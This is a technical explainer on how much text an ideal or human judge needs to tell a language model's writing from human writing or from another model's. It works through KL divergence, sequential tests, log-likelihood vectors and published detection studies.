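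The two kinds of error often have different costs. If α is the share of human texts that the judge mistakes for the model's, and β is the share of the model's texts that pass as human, the average on human text becomes

[(1 − α) ln((1 − α)/β) + α ln(α/(1 − β))] / D.

Lecture notes from LTCC, a London centre for doctoral teaching in mathematics, give the formula in this general form. Suppose a teacher is willing to wrongly accuse one student in a thousand and to miss one machine-written essay in ten. If D is 0.14 nats in both directions, the ideal judge needs on average about 16 tokens to clear a human text and about 42 to identify a machine-written one.

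### The token count at 0.14 nats

The figure of 0.14 nats per token comes from Liu, who put an estimate of the computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, into the Hoffmann scaling law. GPT-4 is post-trained, so at best the figure describes the base model behind it. With this figure, the formula gives about 13 tokens (1.758/0.14) for 90% confidence and about 32 (4.503/0.14) for 99%. The re-fitted scaling law gives about 0.08 nats per token for the same computing power, which raises the counts to about 21 and 54.

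Liu uses a simpler rule, ln 10 divided by the distance, for a judge who stops at odds of 10 to 1. At 0.14 nats, this rule gives 16 tokens, while the full formula gives between 13 and 14. The simpler estimate is too high because it treats every text as ending at the correct threshold, when some end at the wrong one and lower the average evidence the judge collects.

Individual texts can take far more or fewer tokens than the average. Liu describes the total as a random walk with drift. If each token's evidence is roughly normally distributed, a drift of 0.14 comes with a standard deviation of about 0.53, nearly four times as large. Steps this large also cause some overshoot, which adds two or three tokens to each average.

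### Texts of a fixed length

A judge often gets a complete text, such as an essay or a product review, and can't ask for more. With even starting odds, the judge does best by choosing the source that gives the whole text the higher probability, as shown by the sign of S. The judge's accuracy is then (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two sources. TV is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the two sources' probabilities. For a single Walden Pond ending, the TV between the human distribution and model A is 0.15, so the judge is right 57.5% of the time.

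There are too many possible 50-token texts to list, so researchers bound TV instead of computing it exactly. By Pinsker's inequality, TV over n tokens is at most √(nD/2). An accuracy of 99% requires a TV of 0.98, so when D is 0.14 nats per token, a judge needs at least 14 tokens. This bound is weak, because the sequential test needs 32 tokens on average and a test of fixed length can't do better.

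The Chernoff information C, which measures how fast both kinds of error can shrink together, gives an upper bound on the number of tokens needed. *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* proves that 1 − TV is at most e^(−C), with C taken over the whole text. When two sources differ slightly at every token, C is about D/4 per token. If D is 0.14 nats per token, 112 tokens are therefore enough for 99% accuracy.

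A normal approximation gives a figure between these bounds. The average of q/p over human tokens is Σ p(q/p) = Σ q = 1, so e^(−S) also averages 1 on human text. If S is normal with mean m and variance v, the average of e^(−S) is e^(−m + v/2), which equals 1 only if v = 2m. The mean after n tokens is nD, so the variance is 2nD. The judge is right about a human text when S is positive, which gives

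accuracy ≈ Φ(√(nD/2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For 99% accuracy, nD must be about 10.8, or 77 tokens at 0.14 nats.

| Accuracy | Sequential test, average tokens | Fixed length, tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13 | 23 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 19 | 39 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 32 | 77 | 2.4 |
| 99.9% | 49 | 136 | 2.8 |

The sequential test saves tokens because the judge can stop early on easy texts and keep reading difficult ones. As the required accuracy approaches 100%, the number of tokens a fixed-length test needs approaches 4 times the sequential test's average.

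Running an ordinary detector repeatedly until it gives a positive result is the wrong way to get these savings. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a website that labels an account as a model at the first positive result. If the detector is right about 99% of human texts, a human who posts 100 texts has a 63% chance of being mislabelled.

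Their own test doesn't require the sources' exact probabilities. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and, for each new text, bets on the difference between that text's detector score and the score of a known human text. If a human is writing, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever grows to 1/α units is at most α. To keep the false positive rate to at most 5%, the test classifies the source as a model once the money has grown twentyfold. Without exact probabilities, the test can need many texts. The bound on the average number grows roughly fourfold to sixteenfold when the average difference in scores halves. The derivation of this bound assumes that the texts are independent.

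### What researchers have proved about language models

A judge may want to hold the rate of false accusations fixed, at 1% for example, and miss as few of the model's texts as possible. By Stein's lemma, the share of the model's texts it misses then shrinks roughly as e^(−nD) as texts get longer, where n is the number of tokens and D is the divergence per token from human to model. If the judge instead wants both error rates to shrink exponentially, neither can shrink as fast as it would with the other held fixed. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hypothesis testing asymptotics II* sets out this trade-off.

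Varshney and colleagues applied Stein's lemma to language models. Under the lemma, the chance of missing a model's text falls exponentially with its length, at a rate equal to the divergence, which is the model's loss minus the entropy of human text. That entropy is the same for every model, so a model with a lower loss is harder to detect.

The rate is only accurate for long texts. At 0.14 nats per token, e^(−nD) falls to 1% after 33 tokens. But if the judge allows a 1% rate of false accusations, the normal approximation gives a miss rate of about 24% at that length. *Asymptotic Estimates in Information Theory with Non-Vanishing Error Probabilities* (Tan, 2015) covers Strassen's correction to Stein's lemma for this kind of test. The correction grows with the square root of the length, while the main term, nD, grows in proportion to the length, so the correction matters a lot in short texts.

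Treating tokens as independent can make detection harder. For example, a model that used every word at its human frequency but put the words in random order would be undetectable from word frequencies alone, but obvious to anyone who looked at the order. Results for independent tokens therefore don't always limit what is possible for real text, although Varshney and colleagues argue that they do, because they think assuming independence only makes detection easier.

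The second half of Varshney and colleagues' paper is about the best model one could build by counting how often each token follows each sequence of k tokens in a training text. An existing theorem bounds how far such a model is from the language in Ornstein distance, the smallest share of positions at which paired texts from the two sources must differ. To get from this to a limit on detection, they need a bound on the KL divergence in terms of the Ornstein distance. They conjecture such a bound, then use it to conjecture a limit on how detectable these models are. Taken literally, the first conjecture can't be right for long texts, because it compares the total divergence, which grows with length, with a distance that doesn't. Using the divergence per token would avoid this problem, but they don't prove that version either.

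Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, were responding to a claim that detection becomes impossible as the total variation distance between human and machine text shrinks. Their answer is that the claim applies to one sample at a time, and that a judge with many samples from the same source can still succeed. They measure success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text. If the total variation distance for one sample is δ, their first theorem gives the number of samples for an AUROC of ε as proportional to

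(1/δ²) ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For δ = 0.1 and an AUROC of 0.99, the formula in their proof gives about 530 samples. Each sample is a sentence, so this is much more text than 530 tokens. The proof shows that this many samples are enough, but fewer may be enough too, although the theorem's notation suggests a minimum. The proof assumes that the best detector reaches an upper limit on AUROC, which it generally doesn't. Correcting this changes the constant but not how the number of samples depends on δ.

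The paper's second theorem allows for dependence between sentences. It divides a text into independent groups, such as passages on different topics, and adds a term to the number of sentences needed. This term grows with the size of each group and with how strongly its sentences depend on each other. Ten sentences on one topic can therefore provide less evidence than ten independent ones.

In their experiments, detection improved with length. When they gave a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 73% to 97%. They also estimated the best possible AUROC from the frequencies of word sequences, and this estimate rose from 58% for single words to 97% for sequences of six. The second result is weaker evidence because they used only 500 passages from each source. Most six-word sequences occur only once in a collection that small, so even two sets of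 human passages would look very different by this measure.

### When tokens depend on each other

Wald's derivation treats tokens as independent draws from one fixed pair of distributions, which is a poor description of writing. But the first step, which gave the error rates, used only the probabilities of whole texts, so it holds for any kind of dependence between tokens. The LTCC notes state the underlying identity for an arbitrary sequence of random variables. An ideal judge who stops at odds of 99 to 1 is therefore right at least 99% of the time on real text too, though dependence can change the average number of tokens the judge needs.

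Barnett and Besiroglu deal with this by modelling language as a stationary and ergodic process. In a stationary process, the probabilities are the same wherever a reader starts. In an ergodic process, a single long enough text is representative of everything the source could produce. Liu describes an ergodic speaker as someone who has only one speech, so any two long recordings are shifted copies of each other over long stretches.

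Under these assumptions, the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem guarantees that the average −ln p per token in one long human text approaches the entropy. A generalized version guarantees that the average −ln q approaches the model's loss. S/n is the second average minus the first, so it approaches loss minus entropy, which is D. The evidence therefore accumulates at the same long-run rate as with independent tokens, and Barnett and Besiroglu reuse Wald's formula.

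The theorem describes the limit of very long texts and doesn't determine how soon the average settles down. A test that ends after 13 or 32 tokens is far from that limit. A model may also be much closer to human writing in one part of a text than in another, since an email opens with a greeting and a scientific paper ends with references.

Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that language is neither stationary nor ergodic. Their reason is that a word may depend on words arbitrarily far back, but an ergodic process can also have long memory. A more serious violation is that human text is a mixture of different kinds of text. A legal contract doesn't gradually turn into a love letter, so no single text, however long, is representative of all human writing. In *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Nuño Sempere asks whether language is supposed to be ergodic over the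 texts people have written or over all those they might write, and whether papers with new scientific discoveries would fit the assumption.

Liu solves this by dividing the source into ergodic parts and applying the theorem to each. But each part then has its own distance, so the average distance no longer gives the right token count for the mixture. Suppose a model is 0.24 nats per token from human text on half of all documents and 0.04 on the other half. The average distance is 0.14, for which the formula gives 32 tokens at 99% confidence. But the judge needs about 19 tokens on the first half and 113 on the second, for an average of 66. Variation in distance always raises the average token count, because the documents on which the model is closest to human text need so many more tokens.

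### Rare giveaways

The formula can be far off even when tokens are independent. The earlier nearly perfect model, which puts 1% of its probability on tokens no human would write, like "refrigerator", is only 0.010 nats per token from human text. For that distance, the formula gives about 450 tokens at 99% confidence.

That is about right when a human is writing. Each ordinary token is slightly more probable under human authorship, because the model assigns 1% of its probability to impossible tokens. The total rises by 0.010 per token and reaches the threshold of 4.595 after 458 tokens. When the model is writing, the judge can decide at the first impossible token, which appears after 100 tokens on average. About 1% of the model's texts reach 458 tokens without one, and the judge wrongly accepts them as human. Because the judge stops there, it reads 99 tokens on average.

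At a length of 458 tokens, 99% of the model's texts contain a giveaway. This agrees with Stein's lemma, since 0.99ⁿ equals e^(−nD) here. But Barnett and Besiroglu define k-performance as the average number of samples from the model that a judge needs. For the ideal judge that number is 99, less than a quarter of the 458 estimated from the loss.

The formulas for fixed lengths do badly here too. The judge needs 390 tokens for 99% accuracy, but the normal approximation gives 1,077 because it assumes that evidence arrives in many small steps. The total variation distance per token is 0.01, so if each token counts as a sample, the bound from Chakraborty and colleagues gives about 53,000 tokens for an AUROC of 0.99, although 390 are enough for that as well.

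Sempere objected to Wald's approximation because a judge's certainty would not stop close to the threshold if a model's output were nearly indistinguishable from a human's but had occasional clear tells. Examples of such tells are badly drawn hands in computer-generated art and unnatural moves in chess. He still considered the approximation reasonable overall and didn't expect it to cause much error.

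A milder example separates the overshoot from the difference between the two KL divergences. Suppose people do write the odd tokens, but only once in 100,000 tokens, while the model still writes them once in 100. The divergence from model to human is now finite, at 0.059 nats, so the formula gives 76 tokens for 99% confidence. The judge needs about 108, because some of the evidence is wasted. One odd token provides 6.9 nats, but a judge starting with no evidence needs only 4.6.

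The starting odds also matter more when the evidence is this lopsided. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, analyse the case in which one source has a small probability of producing a symbol that the other never produces. Suppose that only the model produces this symbol, and that one text in a thousand comes from the model. The judge then needs about 230 tokens to make a tenth as many errors as someone who always answers "human", because a single occurrence of the symbol proves that the model wrote the text, whatever the starting odds. If instead one text in a thousand is human, the judge needs about 920 tokens to make a tenth as many errors as someone who always answers "model", because the only evidence for a human author is the absence of the symbol, which builds up slowly.

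### The direction problem

Recognizing the model's own text depends on the divergence from model to human, which loss doesn't measure. Liu expresses this divergence as the loss a human would have when predicting the model's text, minus the entropy of that text. Liu assumes that when the model is close enough to the human, the first quantity is close to the model's loss and the second is close to the human entropy.

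The assumption is sound if the two sources give similar probabilities to every token. Both divergences are then close to half the average squared relative difference between the probabilities, so they are nearly equal. A low loss doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are similar for every token, because it is an average and they can still differ enormously on a few tokens.

Two invented models, both 0.14 nats per token from human text, show how much the number of tokens an ideal judge needs can differ from the formula's estimate, which is 32 for both. The first model puts 13% of its probability on tokens that no human would write and is otherwise perfect. The judge recognizes its output after about 8 tokens on average. The second model's text looks ordinary, but it gives a combined probability of only about 3 in a billion to a group of unusual tokens that make up 1% of human writing. The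 judge needs about 458 tokens of its text for 99% confidence.

The context also differs. In a loss test, the model predicts each token from preceding text that people wrote. When it generates a long text, it continues its own earlier output, and a small oddity near the beginning can lead to passages unlike anything in the test. Loss on human text doesn't directly measure how the model continues from such passages.

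The sampling method also changes a model's output. Most systems have a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower one shifts probability toward tokens that were already likely. The table applies temperature to the Walden Pond sentence, using a model that starts from the human probabilities and moves 1% of the probability to "refrigerator". The judge knows the temperature.

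| Temperature | Frequency of "refrigerator" | Divergence from human to model (nats) | Average tokens of model text for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.010 | 99 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 243 | 0.008 | about 240 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 3,700 | 0.059 | about 80 |

Lowering the temperature slightly removes most of the giveaways and makes the model much harder to recognize. At 0.5 the giveaways have almost disappeared, but the model writes "blue" two-thirds of the time instead of half, and the judge notices the lack of variety. Developers normally report a model's loss at a temperature of 1, so for the same published loss, the judge could need any of the three token counts, depending on the temperature used to generate the text.

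## Telling two models apart

A loss gap shows which of two models predicts human text better. How easily a judge could tell which of them wrote a text depends on how different the models are, as measured by the KL divergence between them, which the loss gap does not determine.

### Equal losses, different models

Suppose models G and H both copy the human probabilities for the end of the Walden Pond sentence almost perfectly. G puts 1% of its probability on "refrigerator" and H puts 1% on "toaster", words that people never write there. Both models have a loss 0.010 nats above the entropy, so the loss gap between them is zero. Every word that people write there has the same probability under G as under H, so no amount of human text can separate the two models.

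A judge who knows that either G or H wrote a text can tell which one with certainty at the first "refrigerator" or "toaster", which appears after 100 words on average. The KL divergence from G to H is infinite, because G sometimes writes a word that H never would. If each model instead gave the other's odd word a probability of one in a million, the divergence would be 0.092 nats, about nine times either model's distance from human text. G and H have the same loss, as two identical models would, so a loss gap of zero is compatible with any divergence.

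A larger gap doesn't guarantee that the models are easy to tell apart. Suppose people write some unusual word once in every 100 words. Model A matches people exactly, while model B writes the unusual word only once in every 24,000 words and uses all other words in the same proportions as people do. The loss gap is 0.045 nats. If B is writing, almost the only evidence is the absence of the unusual word, and an ideal judge needs about 460 words to be 99% confident.

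### What the losses can bound

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point can't be shorter than the direct route. KL divergence does not obey it, since G and H are each 0.010 nats from human text but infinitely far from each other. Total variation distance does:

TV(A, B) ≤ TV(A, human) + TV(human, B).

G and H each have a total variation distance of 0.01 from the human distribution, so they can be at most 0.02 apart, and a judge who sees a single word can't be right more than 51% of the time. (The actual distance between them is 0.01.)

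Pinsker's inequality turns this into a bound based on the losses. If models A and B are D_A and D_B nats per token from human text, then over n tokens

TV(A, B) ≤ √(nD_A/2) + √(nD_B/2).

For distances of 0.14 and 0.185 nats, which differ by 0.045, the right-hand side is 0.57 for one token and exceeds 1 for four or more. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound is useless at those lengths. It proves only that a judge needs at least three tokens to be right 99% of the time. Calculating the bound also requires an estimate of the entropy of human text, which isn't needed to calculate the loss gap.

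### Estimating the divergence from samples

There are far too many possible texts to calculate the KL divergence between two models exactly. The simplest way to estimate it is to sample texts from the first model and average the log ratio of the first model's probability to the second's.

This method can give a negative estimate from a short sample, although a KL divergence is never negative. Models A and C from the earlier Walden Pond example show how this happens. A gives "blue", "clear" and "green" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and C swaps the last two. The log ratio is 0 when A writes "blue", 1.099 when it writes "clear", and −1.099 when it writes "green". The long-run average is the true divergence of 0.220 nats, but if "green" comes up more often than "clear" in a short sample, the estimate is negative.

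Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, remove part of this noise. The first model still writes the text, but at each position they replace the log ratio for the sampled token with the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. In the example, this gives 0.220 whichever word A writes. In a longer text some randomness remains, because the sampled tokens determine the contexts that follow. The estimate is correct on average and never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple method. The method adds little computation, because a model has to calculate all the next-token probabilities anyway to pick a token.

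Their test compared a small model that writes film reviews with a copy trained further to write positive ones. They generated 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts and found an average divergence of 6.76 for a whole continuation. With one continuation per prompt, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.16 for the simple method and 0.11 for theirs, so their method needs about half as many samples for the same precision.

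A popular alternative, proposed by Schulman in 2020, adds a correction to each log ratio so that the result is never negative. In theory this estimate is also correct on average. In the same test it was 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. The correction contains the ratio of the original model's probability to the copy's, which is enormous for negative reviews because the original model writes them readily and the copy almost never does.

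The exact next-token comparison works only if both models have the same tokenizer. Sampling also takes a lot of compute for large collections, since a thousand models make about half a million pairs.

### Log-likelihood vectors

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) compares models without generating any text. Each of 1,018 models assigns log probabilities to the same 10,000 passages from the Pile, and these form the model's log-likelihood vector. Each model scores the passages only once, however many others it is compared with. Because the probabilities are for whole passages, models with different tokenizers can be compared.

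Subtracting one model's vector from another's gives a difference for each passage. The mean of these differences is the loss gap, in nats per passage. Half their variance is an estimate of the KL divergence between the models:

KL(A‖B) ≈ ½ Var[ln A(x) − ln B(x)],

where x is a passage of human text.

When the log ratio r = ln(A/B) is small, the KL divergence from A to B is close to half the variance of r on text from A. On that text, the average of e^(−r) is exactly 1. For small r, e^(−r) is close to 1 − r + r²/2, so the average of r, which is the KL divergence, must be close to half the average of r², which is nearly the variance. If both models are close to human text, r varies about as much on human text as on A's. The average of r does change, because on human text it equals the loss gap, which can be zero.

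Half the variance is an accurate approximation of the KL divergence when the models are similar. For example, two models might both give "blue" a probability of 0.5, while one gives "clear" 0.26 and "green" 0.24 and the other gives "clear" 0.24 and "green" 0.26. The KL divergence between them and half the variance are both 0.0016 nats. The approximation is less accurate for A and C, whose probabilities for "clear" and "green" differ by a factor of three. Half the variance is 0.302 nats, but the KL divergence is 0.220 nats.

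Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, tested a version of the method for replies to prompts by comparing its estimates with sampled ones. For eight post-trained models and 10,000 prompts, the two methods ranked the pairs of models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. For 24 models and 1,000 prompts, the correlation was 0.83. These results support using the method to find which models are most alike. They don't show that the absolute values are accurate, since the rank correlation would be just as high if every estimate were ten times too large.

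### A scale for the divergence between models

Kishino and colleagues used log-likelihood vectors to find typical divergences for different kinds of change to a model. They mainly studied Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. To isolate the effect of the random seed, which sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data, they compared seven training runs of the 410-million-parameter version. They left out two other runs whose loss spiked during training, so the result describes runs without such spikes.

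The sequential test requires 6.5 bits of evidence, on average, for 99% confidence. The last column of the table is this number divided by each estimate.

| Models compared | Estimated KL divergence (bits per byte) | Text an ideal judge would need (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies 1,000 training steps apart, late in training | 0.011 (median) | 590 |
| Different random seeds | about 0.1 | 65 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 0.15 to 1.7 | 43 to 4 |
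| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 (median) | 16 |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 (median) | 7 |
| Random pairs across all types | 2.2 (median) | 3 |

Training runs that differ only in their seed normally end with very similar losses, but an ideal judge would need only about 65 bytes of text, or 14 tokens, to tell which of two such models wrote it.

In *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models*, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter base model was closer to the company's separate 16-billion-parameter base model, at 0.19 bits per byte, than to its own chat version, at 0.36. Post-training had changed the model's predictions more than a difference in size and architecture had. CodeGemma 2B, a Google model for computer code, was 2.5 bits per byte from its nearest relative.

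The distance between two models' parameters is a poor measure of how much their predictions differ, because many different parameter settings produce nearly the same predictions. Late in Pythia's training, the squared distance between parameters grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the KL divergence grew only about 1.6-fold for a tenfold increase in steps.

### Why the larger estimates are probably too high

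The estimate of 1.7 bits per byte for the smallest and largest Pythia models is implausible. It would mean that the small model's loss on the large model's text was at least 1.7 bits per byte, while Kishino and colleagues estimate the entropy of their human passages at only 0.71. The two models were trained on the same collection of text, so the small one should predict the large one's text better than that. The last row of the table is just as implausible, because three bytes is shorter than the average token.

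The half-variance formula assumes the log ratio is small, but these log ratios are for whole passages. The passages average 972 bytes, or about 216 tokens, so even the seed figure of 0.1 bits per byte comes to 67 nats per passage. The formula can still work if that total comes from many small, unrelated differences on individual tokens, because their variances and divergences both add up across the passage. It fails if one model is consistently better on some passages and the other is consistently better on the rest.

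Suppose model A matches human text exactly on half of all passages and is 0.1 nats per token away on the other half, and model B is the reverse. The divergence between them is about 0.1 nats per token on every passage. Over 216 tokens, A's total loss averages 21.6 nats lower than B's on the passages A matches and 21.6 nats higher on the rest. This adds 467 to the variance of the difference in total loss, while ordinary variation between tokens adds only 43. Estimating the divergence as half the variance therefore gives 255 nats per passage, or 1.2 nats per token, which is twelve times the true value, and the error grows with passage length.

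Oyama and colleagues similarly split the variance into the variation between possible replies to the same prompt and the variation between prompts in the average log ratio. They show that the second part becomes negligible as the models approach the source of the text, but warn that the approximation may fail when the models are not close enough. Estimates for models of different types or sizes are likely to be inflated the most, because such models often have different strengths. The seed figure should be inflated less, because the runs share their data and design, but it could still be too high. If the true value were half as large, the judge would need 130 bytes.

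The choice of passages could also cause error. Kishino and colleagues repeated the calculation for copies of one Pythia model with 10,000 new passages from the Pile, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.99. The first estimates were therefore not due to a chance selection of passages, but other kinds of text could still give a different scale.

### Getting closer to people but not to each other

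Models that differ only in their seed share a tokenizer, so researchers can compare their next-token probabilities directly. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using five seeds per size. It calculates the exact KL divergence at 4,662 positions in human text.

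The models started out alike, because an untrained model gives nearly equal probabilities to all tokens. Between about step 16 and step 256 they became more alike as they all learned how common each token is. From step 256 to about step 2,000 they moved sharply apart as they began to use context. After that the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun.

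The loss fell throughout, so every model was getting closer to human text during the third period, even though the models were getting further from each other. Each was learning to use context in its own way. Someone who looked only at the loss curves would have thought the models were similar and improving together.

By the end of training, models with different seeds agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They disagreed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and their predictions for rare tokens were further apart than before training. A judge trying to tell which model wrote a passage should therefore learn more from its rarer words.

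### How much human text a comparison needs

To find out which model predicts people better, we measure the loss gap on a sample of human text, but the sample may be too small to tell. Suppose A's true loss is 0.045 nats per token lower than B's. Each token then adds 0.045, on average, to the log likelihood ratio in A's favour. About 100 tokens may not be enough for 99% confidence that A is better, even though they bring the expected log likelihood ratio to ln 99, or 4.595.

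This would be roughly right if one of the models had written the text. But people wrote it, so both hypotheses that the likelihood ratio compares, that A wrote it and that B did, are false. If A were the source and each token added only a little evidence, an average of 0.045 per token would come with a standard deviation of about 0.30. When neither model is the source, the standard deviation can be much larger for the same average.

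The seed figure of 0.1 bits per byte gives a plausible standard deviation. At 4.5 bytes per token, it equals 0.31 nats per token. This estimates half the variance, so the variance is 0.62 and the standard deviation is about 0.8 nats per token. Pairing this with a gap of 0.045 is only an illustration, since the gap between any two seeds could be smaller. After 100 tokens, A would lead by about 4.5 nats on average, with a standard deviation of about 8. B, the worse model, would lead on more than a quarter of such texts. A judge who stopped as soon as the odds reached 99 to 1 would read about 33 tokens on average and choose B about a third of the time.

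The usual standard requires the measured gap to be at least twice its standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tokens. With a standard deviation of 0.79 and a true gap of 0.045, solving 2 × 0.79/√n = 0.045 gives about 1,200 tokens, twelve times the naive answer. At that length, the measured gap would still fall below two standard errors by chance half the time. A 90% chance of passing the threshold requires about 3,300 tokens.

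The number of tokens needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of 0.01 takes about 25,000 tokens to reach two standard errors. It also grows with the variance. For a gap of 0.045, the median pair of models of the same type would need about 12,000 tokens, and the median pair across all types about 27,000.

These counts use only the variance of the passage totals, which Kishino and colleagues measured on human text, so they don't depend on whether half the variance is a good estimate of the KL divergence. But they assume that the tokens come from many separate passages. If one model is consistently better on some kinds of text, 1,200 tokens from a single article are much weaker evidence than six passages of 200 tokens on different subjects. It is safest to calculate the gap for each document and base the standard error on the variation between documents.

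Using the same documents for both models also reduces sampling error. Suppose each model's average loss varies by 0.5 nats per token between passages because some are harder than others. If the models scored different passages, each would need about 1,000 of them before a gap of 0.045 reached two standard errors. If they score the same passages, the differences in difficulty largely cancel, and six passages are enough.

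Sampling error is rarely the main problem with a large test set. On 10,000 passages like those of Kishino and colleagues, the standard error for two seeds would be about 0.0005 nats per token, and a gap of 0.045 would be more than 80 times that. Differences in context length, tokenizer or training data would then be much more likely than chance to produce a false result.

### Finding out which model wrote a text

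If a text comes from one of several known models, each equally likely beforehand, the best rule is to pick the model that gives the whole text the highest probability. Radvand, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2025) study a version of this rule in *Zero-Shot Statistical Tests for LLM-Generated Text Detection using Finite Sample Concentration Inequalities*. One of their examples is a university that lets students use its own assistant but no other. Their test attributes a text to an outside model if the text's average loss is lower under that model than under every permitted one.

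They prove that both kinds of error fall exponentially with the length of the text, provided that the average KL divergence between the models stays above some minimum. They add that this holds even if the minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of tokens, but their bound does not support that. For small divergences, the bound's exponent is proportional to N times the square of the divergence. If the divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, that product stays constant, so the bound doesn't shrink as the text gets longer. Because the divergence is squared, halving a small divergence also quadruples the length of text their bound requires, while an ideal judge needs only twice as much.

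In their experiment, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Falcon 7B and Qwen3 32B each wrote 300-token continuations of the openings of 500 news articles and 500 Wikipedia paragraphs. Each model in turn was the suspect, tested against the other three. The test wrongly attributed at most 2% of the other models' texts to the suspect. In most cases it identified all of the suspect's own texts, but it missed 14% of Llama 3's news articles and 10% of its Wikipedia paragraphs.

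The misses may come from comparing average losses per token when the models have different tokenizers. Llama 3's vocabulary is about four times as large as Llama 2's, so its tokens tend to be longer and its loss per token higher, which would make the test less likely to identify Llama 3 as the source. Comparing the total log probability of the text would avoid this bias. A lack of evidence is an unlikely cause, because 300 tokens would provide about 135 bits at the seed figure of 0.1 bits per byte, and these models should differ more than models trained from different seeds do.

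Radvand and colleagues also test whether a particular model, A, wrote a text when the alternatives are unknown. If A wrote the text, its average loss on that text should be close to the average entropy of its next-token probabilities. The test attributes the text to A when they are close enough. To guarantee that the test rarely attributes another source's text to A, they assume that the KL divergence from that source to A is larger than A's entropy. For a model with an entropy near 2 nats per token, few realistic alternatives would have such a large divergence. They note that a weaker condition is enough, that A's loss on the other source's text differs from A's entropy.

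Even the weaker condition can fail for models that are easy to tell apart. Model A in the Walden Pond example has an entropy of 0.90 nats. Suppose another model writes "blue" 76% of the time, "clear" 4% and "green" 20%. A's average loss on the other model's words is also 0.90, because the extra "blue" offsets the extra "green". The test would attribute the other model's text to A however long the text was, while an ideal judge who knew both models would need about 19 words to tell them apart.

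### Checking which model an interface serves

Companies that offer online access to an open model may run a quantized or modified copy without telling customers. Checking for this is easier than identifying the author of a single text, because the customer can choose the prompts and request as many replies as they can afford.

Some interfaces return token probabilities with the text. The customer can then compare these probabilities with those from a reference copy of the model, which is much more informative than the text alone. Kishino and colleagues found that 8-bit quantization changed related models in nearly the same way. Across eight Llama 2 models, the changes in the log-likelihood vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical directions. For nine models chosen at random, the average was 0.67. A customer who suspects quantization therefore knows roughly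 which passages' log-likelihoods should change most.

If the interface returns only text, the customer can send the same prompts to it and to a reference copy of the model, then test whether the two sets of replies differ by more than chance. This is called model equality testing. The customer could use Chen and Wang's betting test for this, with the reference copy's replies in place of known human texts.

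A customer who can't see probabilities needs many replies to detect a small change. Suppose the reference copy answers a question with "blue" 50% of the time and the model behind the interface answers "blue" 45% of the time. If the customer only counts how often each answers "blue", it takes about 800 replies from each for the difference to reach two standard errors. If the customer already knows the reference copy's probability, about 400 replies from the interface are enough. Longer replies contain more evidence, but the customer needs a scoring method that detects the difference. The provider's settings also complicate the test, because a different temperature changes the replies even when the model is the one advertised.

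## How real judges compare with the ideal judge

A teacher reading a suspicious essay needs more text than an ideal judge to become equally sure. Barnett and Besiroglu call the ratio of the two amounts the slowdown factor. If the ideal judge needs 32 tokens and the teacher needs 320, the factor is 10. Their forecast depends on this factor, but they had no measurement of it, so they relied on a simple model of human judgment and on their colleagues' guesses.

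### Slow judges and inattentive judges

Barnett and Besiroglu describe two ways a person might fall short of the ideal judge. A slow judge takes in all the evidence but updates too little. With a slowdown factor of 10, a token that should add 0.5 to the log odds adds only 0.05. An inattentive judge updates correctly but notices only some of the evidence, like someone who checks a picture for badly drawn hands and overlooks a single odd pixel. A judge who notices one token in ten, at random, also updates one-tenth as much as the ideal judge on average. Barnett and Besiroglu conclude that the two models make identical predictions "in expectation", and use the slow judge for simplicity.

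The slow judge and the inattentive judge have the same average update but can reach different verdicts. Suppose both read a 77-token text from a model 0.14 nats per token from human text. At that length, the ideal judge is right 99% of the time. The slow judge divides the total evidence by 10, which doesn't change the sign, so this judge always picks the same source as the ideal judge and is also right 99% of the time, though typically only about 75% sure. The inattentive judge sees only about eight of the tokens, and the normal approximation gives this judge an accuracy of 77%.

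The judges also differ if they can keep reading until they feel 90% sure. The slow judge stops when one-tenth of the evidence reaches odds of 9 to 1, when the true odds are about 3.5 billion to 1. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere objects that people could notice that they are slow and correct for it. A judge who is almost never wrong when claiming to be 90% sure has good reason to be more confident, and a slow judge who multiplied every update by 10 would become an ideal judge. The inattentive judge can't improve this way, because that judge's confidence is already accurate, and can only improve by noticing more.

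Sempere suspects that people also sometimes take evidence for one source as evidence for the other. If a judge unknowingly makes this error on 45% of tokens, the average update is again one-tenth of the ideal judge's, because 55% minus 45% is 10%. The table compares all four judges at 0.14 nats per token, ignoring overshoot.

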